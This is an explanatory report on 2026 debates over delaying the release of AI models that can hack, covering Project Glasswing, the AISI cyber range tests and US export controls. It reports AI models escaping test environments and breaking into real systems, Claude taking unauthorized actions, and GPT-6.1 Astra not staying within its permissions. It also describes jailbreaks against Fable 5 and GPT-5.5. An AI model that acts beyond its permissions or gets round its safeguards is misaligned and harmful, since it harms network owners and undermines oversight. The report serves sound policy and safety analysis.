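# Should AI developers in democracies delay releasing models that can hack, when rivals may not?

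## AI hacking ability and the decision to release a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During 2026 the best of these models became able to find software flaws and break into computer networks at or near the level of human specialists, and some developers in the United States began to hold such models back. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to only about fifty organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could secure critical software.

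Whether delaying the release of a model that can hack does any good depends on what others do in the meantime. If a developer withholds a model from its customers while a rival abroad releases an equally dangerous one, the developer gives up the benefits of release and may protect nobody. But a release can also be how the rival, or a criminal, first gets the capability, and in that case delay does much more to protect people.

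Most of the developers who face this choice are American, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In this debate, "national labs" means private domestic companies like these, not government research laboratories. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, in spring 2026 the US government was leaving the choice of safeguards to the companies while reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to admit seventy more organisations to Glasswing. European allies had little access and wondered why a private American firm was making decisions that affected their security.

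The rivals include Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek and, separately, the Chinese state. The companies want products that sell, while the state may also want tools for espionage. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. Russia is the other adversary that Just Security names. Criminal groups do not train frontier models, so they depend on those that others release or fail to guard. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

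### Flaws, exploits and patches

V8 is the part of the Chrome web browser that runs the program code in web pages. A *vulnerability* in V8, for example, is a mistake that lets a malicious page do something the browser should forbid. An *exploit* is a working way to abuse that mistake. A *patch* is the maintainers' fix, which protects people only once their own browsers have installed it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

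OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a test of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI gave Astra twenty serious V8 vulnerabilities, all recently made public, and measured how often it could turn them into exploits. During the test, the model found two zero-days and used them in its attack. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the maintainers.

The episode was defensive because the two flaws were reported. An attacker could have used the same skill to find them and kept quiet. A model's *cyber capability*, its measured ability to find flaws, exploit them and attack networks, is called "dual use" because it also helps defenders make repairs. Over two weeks, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, used a range of models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform.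 They found and fixed several real ones. NCSC NZ's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends that New Zealand's organisations also use models to check code before anyone else runs it.

The same hacking skill helps attackers and defenders find flaws, but defenders then have to write a patch and get it installed. According to Just Security, patches are usually installed weeks to months after their release. That delay used to be tolerable because attackers exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, and writing an exploit took experts a lot of time. A model that writes one within hours removes much of that protection.

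### What the models can do in tests

AISI has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023. In its *narrow tasks*, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. The tasks have four grades of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which is meant for someone with ten or more years in the field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-grade tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025, and that a model first completed an expert task in 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also by AISI, shows that Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of expert tasks by April 2026.

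OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an expert-level score of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two means little, since AISI's figure for Mythos Preview moved by more than four points between evaluations. Their lead of at least 16 points over the other two models is more likely to reflect a real difference.

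AISI also uses such results to estimate the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. These figures are less certain than they look, because experts guessed the duration of most tasks and timed only about a third of them, and only six tasks run to eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so the suite could no longer be used to measure how good the best models were.

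To test models on longer operations, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps together. The best known is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take control of all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps.

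On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with the protections a careful firm would install. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal, so the models had to work one out by experiment.

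| Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 at first report, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
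| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The middle of the year is missing from the table. By August, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported in a joint assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart; a closed model is one that customers can reach only through the developer's service.)

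Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but its failure is less informative than it seems because AISI says the model might succeed with more time or computing power, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

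### The missing defenders

Nobody was guarding any of these networks. The Last Ones has no security team, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watches for the intruder and responds. AISI also notes that the network is small, lacks the cloud services most firms use, and had one of Windows' built-in protections turned off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still without passwords.

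*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a defender would change the results. It had AI agents attack several test networks, first undefended and then defended by other AI agents. With defenders, the attackers' success rate fell from between 41 and 100% to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. That is a large effect, but the strongest model tested was Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests, and nobody has yet published the same comparison for the Astra models. The closest is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests by the security firm Irregular in September. It found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52%, about the same as its predecessor's 51%. The lack of a successful attack on a hardened target need not contradict the Zero Energy result, since "hardened"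 has no agreed meaning and the two testers built different targets.

The tests may also understate the danger. AISI calls its Zero Energy findings a lower bound, because better tools around the model, a larger budget or a human operator could all improve on them. Some real networks are no better protected than simulated ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that the best models can take over a small, carefully configured network that nobody is monitoring, but their ability against an alert security team is unknown.

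AISI and CAISI test models with the *safeguards* switched off. These are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that a developer uses to prevent misuse. The scores therefore measure what the model can do without safeguards, but what customers can do with it depends on how the developer releases it.

### The ladder of release

Access to a finished model can widen in five stages. The first is *internal use*, in which only the developer's own staff and automated agents run the model. The second is *government access*, in which official testers can use it before the public does, as happens with some systems under the voluntary agreements described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before its mid-month launch, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más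 difícil del Reino Unido*. The third is *restricted release* to selected organisations, as with Glasswing. The fourth is *general release*, in which any customer may use the model, usually with safeguards. The last is *open weights*, in which the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and alter it.

A developer can offer the same model at two levels of access. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) notes that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has strict safeguards, and that customers who want it for security work must pass a separate check. Developers can also make different release decisions about models with similar capabilities. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview and already generally available, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to its partners.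 OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its scheme, but still released them generally, with safeguards.

The protection that arrangement offers depends on the safeguards, which are imperfect. AISI's testers found a technique that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then revised its defences, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, Digital Watch reports.

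A developer can reverse any stage of release up to and including general release. It can watch how people use the model, ban accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. Releasing the weights permanently removes these options, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, because copies circulate beyond anyone's control and whoever holds one can remove the model's refusals. Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026. The model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks that UK AISI / CAISI asked for.

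A developer that restricts access to a model after releasing it can only control future use. Customers keep any exploits they have already obtained, and rivals keep any outputs they have saved to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Access can also spread without the developer's approval. At least one group got into Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor, and if someone stole a model's weights, the developer would lose about as much control as if it had published them.

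### Four meanings of "delay"

People use "delay" for four different decisions, which have different drawbacks. The most common is *postponing general release*, where ordinary customers wait for a model that already exists and that some partners may already have. A developer can also *limit internal use*, so that its own staff and agents work with the model less or under tighter control. It can *pause training*, so that the more capable model is created later. And it can *withhold the weights*, which every developer of a closed model does permanently, even if it sells access to anyone.

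Much of the disagreement about rivals depends on which kind of delay people mean. Pausing training directly slows the developer's progress. Limiting internal use may do so too, because developers increasingly use AI to automate the research that produces the next model, a trend AISI warned the British prime minister about this autumn. Postponing general release has no such direct effect. The developer forgoes sales and what it would have learned from customers, but its researchers can keep building with the model. Withholding the weights does not slow them at all, and it denies rivals the only form of release that nobody can revoke.

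In what follows, "delay" without further qualification means postponing general release. The other three go by their own names.

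## Models held back or restricted since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published the weights of a small version first, then larger versions in May and August, and the complete model in November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The delay had become less useful in August, when two computer science graduates trained and published a copy about the same size as the full model.

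With GPT-2, OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the model's weights. The American developers who held back models in 2026 were deciding who could use them through a service, and had no plans to publish the weights. Hacking had replaced fake news as the main worry.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the software flaws it had found and exploited in the preceding weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary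 user's account to complete control of the machine. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most recent public model at the time, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders could check only a few of them at the time. Anthropic described some flaws that maintainers had already patched, but for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known. AISI's tests are better evidence that the model was unusually capable.

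Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would matter less. In the meantime, it used Project Glasswing to control who could use Mythos Preview and for what.

The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It gave $2.5 million to two open-source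 security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American civilian networks, on what the model could do. A company official would not tell Axios whether the company had also briefed the Pentagon, with which it had been in a dispute for months. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, was among the roughly fifty organisations with access to the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

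It is unclear whether Anthropic delayed anything in April. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. An even smaller group had been using it before the announcement, so Glasswing widened access. The public went without a model that existed, but nobody can say when Anthropic would have released it for sale if it had been worse at hacking. Graham expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within six to eighteen months, which was his estimate of how much time defenders had.

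At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House objected partly on security grounds. Officials, including the president's AI adviser David Sacks, also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder.

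Any remaining objection had ended by 2 June, when Anthropic, after several weeks of work with the government, admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. They came from over fifteen countries, and most provided critical infrastructure such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other developers will have models of this class within six to twelve months, sooner than Graham forecast, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

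### The release of Fable 5

In the same post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that it knew of no other developer that did. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The statement and the release are hard to reconcile unless the safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June. Anthropic later said that it had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

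Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on the same day, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation for signs of hacking and redirect suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In its system card, the technical report published with the models, Anthropic says that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview.

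Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, including requests from ordinary programmers, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for thirty days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Anthropic released the general abilities of a Mythos-class model to the public nine weeks after the April announcement, but it still restricts the hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presents the public release as a striking change of course. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic opened a programme with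 three tiers of access, to which security professionals can apply, and began moving Glasswing's members into one of them. More defenders can now get the full ability, but each still needs Anthropic's approval.

### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

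The order did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

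Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which made its legal basis public. Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

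Both provisions concern exports, so the order's legality depends on whether using a model counts as one. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 only send it text and get text back; they don't receive the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. The government's best reply may be that foreign developers could use the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. However, the department had said in three earlier advisory opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in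 Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

The concern behind the order came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

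Anthropic thought the finding minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. The government may have worried more about what a better jailbreak would yield. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Testers, including some from the US government, had looked for one before launch without success.

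After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick during the talks, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which reduced friction.

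The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, after almost three weeks. Some Glasswing members waited longer because Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners and the remaining American ones. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

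Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In its own post, Anthropic offered officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their research.

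The government improvised the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary procedure, under which developers could give the government their most capable models for up to thirty days before giving them to trusted partners.

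On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. No formal order required the limited release, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that developers hold models back voluntarily.

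### OpenAI's tiers and the Astra models

Before the government stepped in, OpenAI had already started a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that gives vetted users more of a model's hacking ability than the public gets. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would release it only to a small set of companies through this programme. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public with safeguards.

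At that point Anthropic was withholding its whole model, even for ordinary work, while OpenAI was selling a model with similar abilities and trying to block only the dangerous uses. By June Anthropic had moved to a similar arrangement, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. Customers lose access to far less under this arrangement, but it depends on classifiers and refusals that testers have repeatedly bypassed.

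On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Its *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI then stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began the rollout, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT subscribers.

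The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and OpenAI said it planned to widen that group. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model. The "Critical" rating therefore limited which customers could use Astra for hacking but did little to delay its release.

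OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks for a successor. AISI's test on the Zero Energy range measured how well GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network, not whether it will do so without permission.

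### Pauses over the models' own actions

Anthropic feared what criminals and hostile states would do with Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model did by itself.

Similar worries had grown over the summer of 2026, when models from several developers got out of their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. Anthropic's models were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards when this happened. Anthropic responded by pausing some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security conditions before returning to its previous work.

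Delaying general release would not have prevented any of this, because the developers and their testers were running the models themselves. A developer can reduce this danger only by controlling its own use of a model or pausing its training.

What rivals do also matters less here. If Anthropic stops its model from attacking strangers, those strangers are safer whatever its competitors do, though pausing training may reduce Anthropic's lead.

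### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describing several holds. Press reports have sometimes confused them with one another. The six-week hold applies to the training of a model that does not exist yet, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead presents it as a delay to a model's release.

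Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Amodei said that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The hold is meant to prevent misuse by outsiders and will end when the classifiers are good enough, but no date has been set. It does not affect models already on sale, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

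Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, allowing staff only limited use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. These are mainly precautions against a model acting without permission, although Johnson also gives misuse as a reason.

Anthropic delayed the start of *pretraining* for its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that make models more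 capable to safety-related projects. Anthropic is also setting up new computing systems that should make its weights harder to steal.

Amodei added a smaller restriction, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

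"A six-week delay is very substantial," Amodei wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, six weeks is roughly three tenths of a doubling, which is noticeable but modest. This assumes that Anthropic cannot make up the time later, for example by training with more computing power. The company is also under closer scrutiny than before, because its shares began trading on 19 November.

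Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". On 3 December Rojas still gave January as the start date. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He hopes Anthropic's example will put pressure on other companies, and he proposes legislation that would bind them all.

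The table lists the cases in order. "Misuse" means harm by outsiders who use the model, and "own actions" means harm by a model acting without permission.

| Model and period | Held back | Who still had access | Main worry | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Full weights | OpenAI and some research partners | Misuse | Release in stages, with no strong evidence of misuse |
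| Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April 2026 | General release | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Misuse | Fable 5 on 9 June, but without the hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | All customer access | No customers | Misuse, after a jailbreak | New classifier and promises to the government |
| Claude Mythos 5, from 12 June | All customer access | No customers until 26 June, then approved US organisations | Misuse | Controls lifted on 30 June, with access widening in steps |
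| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | General release | Partners whose names OpenAI shared with the government | Misuse | OpenAI planned wider access within weeks |
| Some training at Anthropic and OpenAI, summer | Training | Not applicable | Mostly own actions | Stronger security and controls |
| GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Full cyber functions | A small group of testers | Misuse | No end announced at launch, though OpenAI planned to admit more users |
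| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Planned October release | No customers | Own actions | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| New Anthropic frontier models, announced 30 November | General release | Not disclosed | Misuse | Open until the classifiers improve |
| One Anthropic frontier model, announced 30 November | Full internal use | Staff, within limits | Mainly own actions | Depends on testing, monitoring and controls |
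| Next Claude model, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Start of pretraining | Nobody, as the model does not exist yet | Theft of weights and poor alignment | Due in January, unless Anthropic extends the delay |

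## The case against delay: restraint at home helps rivals

Opponents of such delays argue that they give an American developer's rivals time to catch up. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until May 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said on the television programme "Kudlow" on 8 June, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against an agency that would have to approve AI models before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

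President Trump has made the same argument. On 21 May he called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the event, saying, according to PBS, that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On 13 September, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether it should do so or accept regulation. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he answered that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some safety measures but called losing the edge to China a national security threat.

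"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He sounded milder by 3 October, when he criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

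None of these three men was talking about a company that chooses to release a hacking model a few weeks late. Sacks was attacking compulsory approval, Trump was answering a question about slowing or regulating the whole industry, and Bessent was rejecting a pause. Sacks has even endorsed voluntary restraint. On 13 September he told any developers who found their unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, "I support your decision to be responsible", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But if every month counts, a voluntary delay would seem to harm the country as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, speaking of delay in general, thinks even one month could add significant risk to American leadership, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic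 and China*.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to models that can hack, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will build the same capability whatever American developers do.
2. Those rivals will not restrain themselves.
3. A delay at home costs the country capability.
4. That loss outweighs the risk of release.

If all four claims are true, a developer that delays gives up something valuable and gets little protection in return. But the claims are separate, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

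Sacks has said the most about whether rivals will build models that can hack. In May he called it the "real issue" that Chinese models could have advanced cyber abilities within about six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) gives a reason to think that rivals could imitate such models fairly cheaply. Much of what a model can do depends on its *harness*, the ordinary software that gives it tools and directs its work. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a company in Prague used a much smaller model and a better harness to reproduce the few cyber abilities that outsiders could verify. This is evidence that rivals can build the capability, but it covers only a small part of what Anthropic claimed.

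The best evidence for the case against delay would be a Chinese model that matched the American ones on the same independent tests, though it would also matter how its developer achieved this. Matthew Ferren is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (June 2026), he expects adversaries to obtain hacking capabilities by jailbreaking public American models, getting into restricted ones, or developing their own. Only in the last case would the rival have succeeded whatever American developers did. In the other two, the rival needs access to an American model, and a developer's decisions about release affect how many people can reach it and how well it is guarded.

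The claim that rivals won't restrain themselves is a forecast. "It's pretty clear they're not going to stop," Sacks said of China in September, in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Testing the forecast would mean checking whether Chinese developers hold back their strongest models, whether Beijing makes them do so, and whether either keeps to it when restraint hurts their interests. But in May, Sacks thought the two governments might find common ground on AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, hopes that Chinese researchers looking at the same problems will agree to slow down together.

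Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on values and partly on probabilities. Bessent says how bad it would be to lose the race, but a decision about one release also requires an estimate of how much delaying it would raise the chance of losing. Suppose that losing to China would be a thousand times as bad as a wave of cyberattacks, and that a delay would certainly prevent the attacks. The delay is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the delay has only an even chance of preventing the attacks, the threshold is half that. Someone who believes the stakes are enormous can therefore reasonably object to a small delay, but only if it would reduce the country's lead.

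### What a delayed release costs the country

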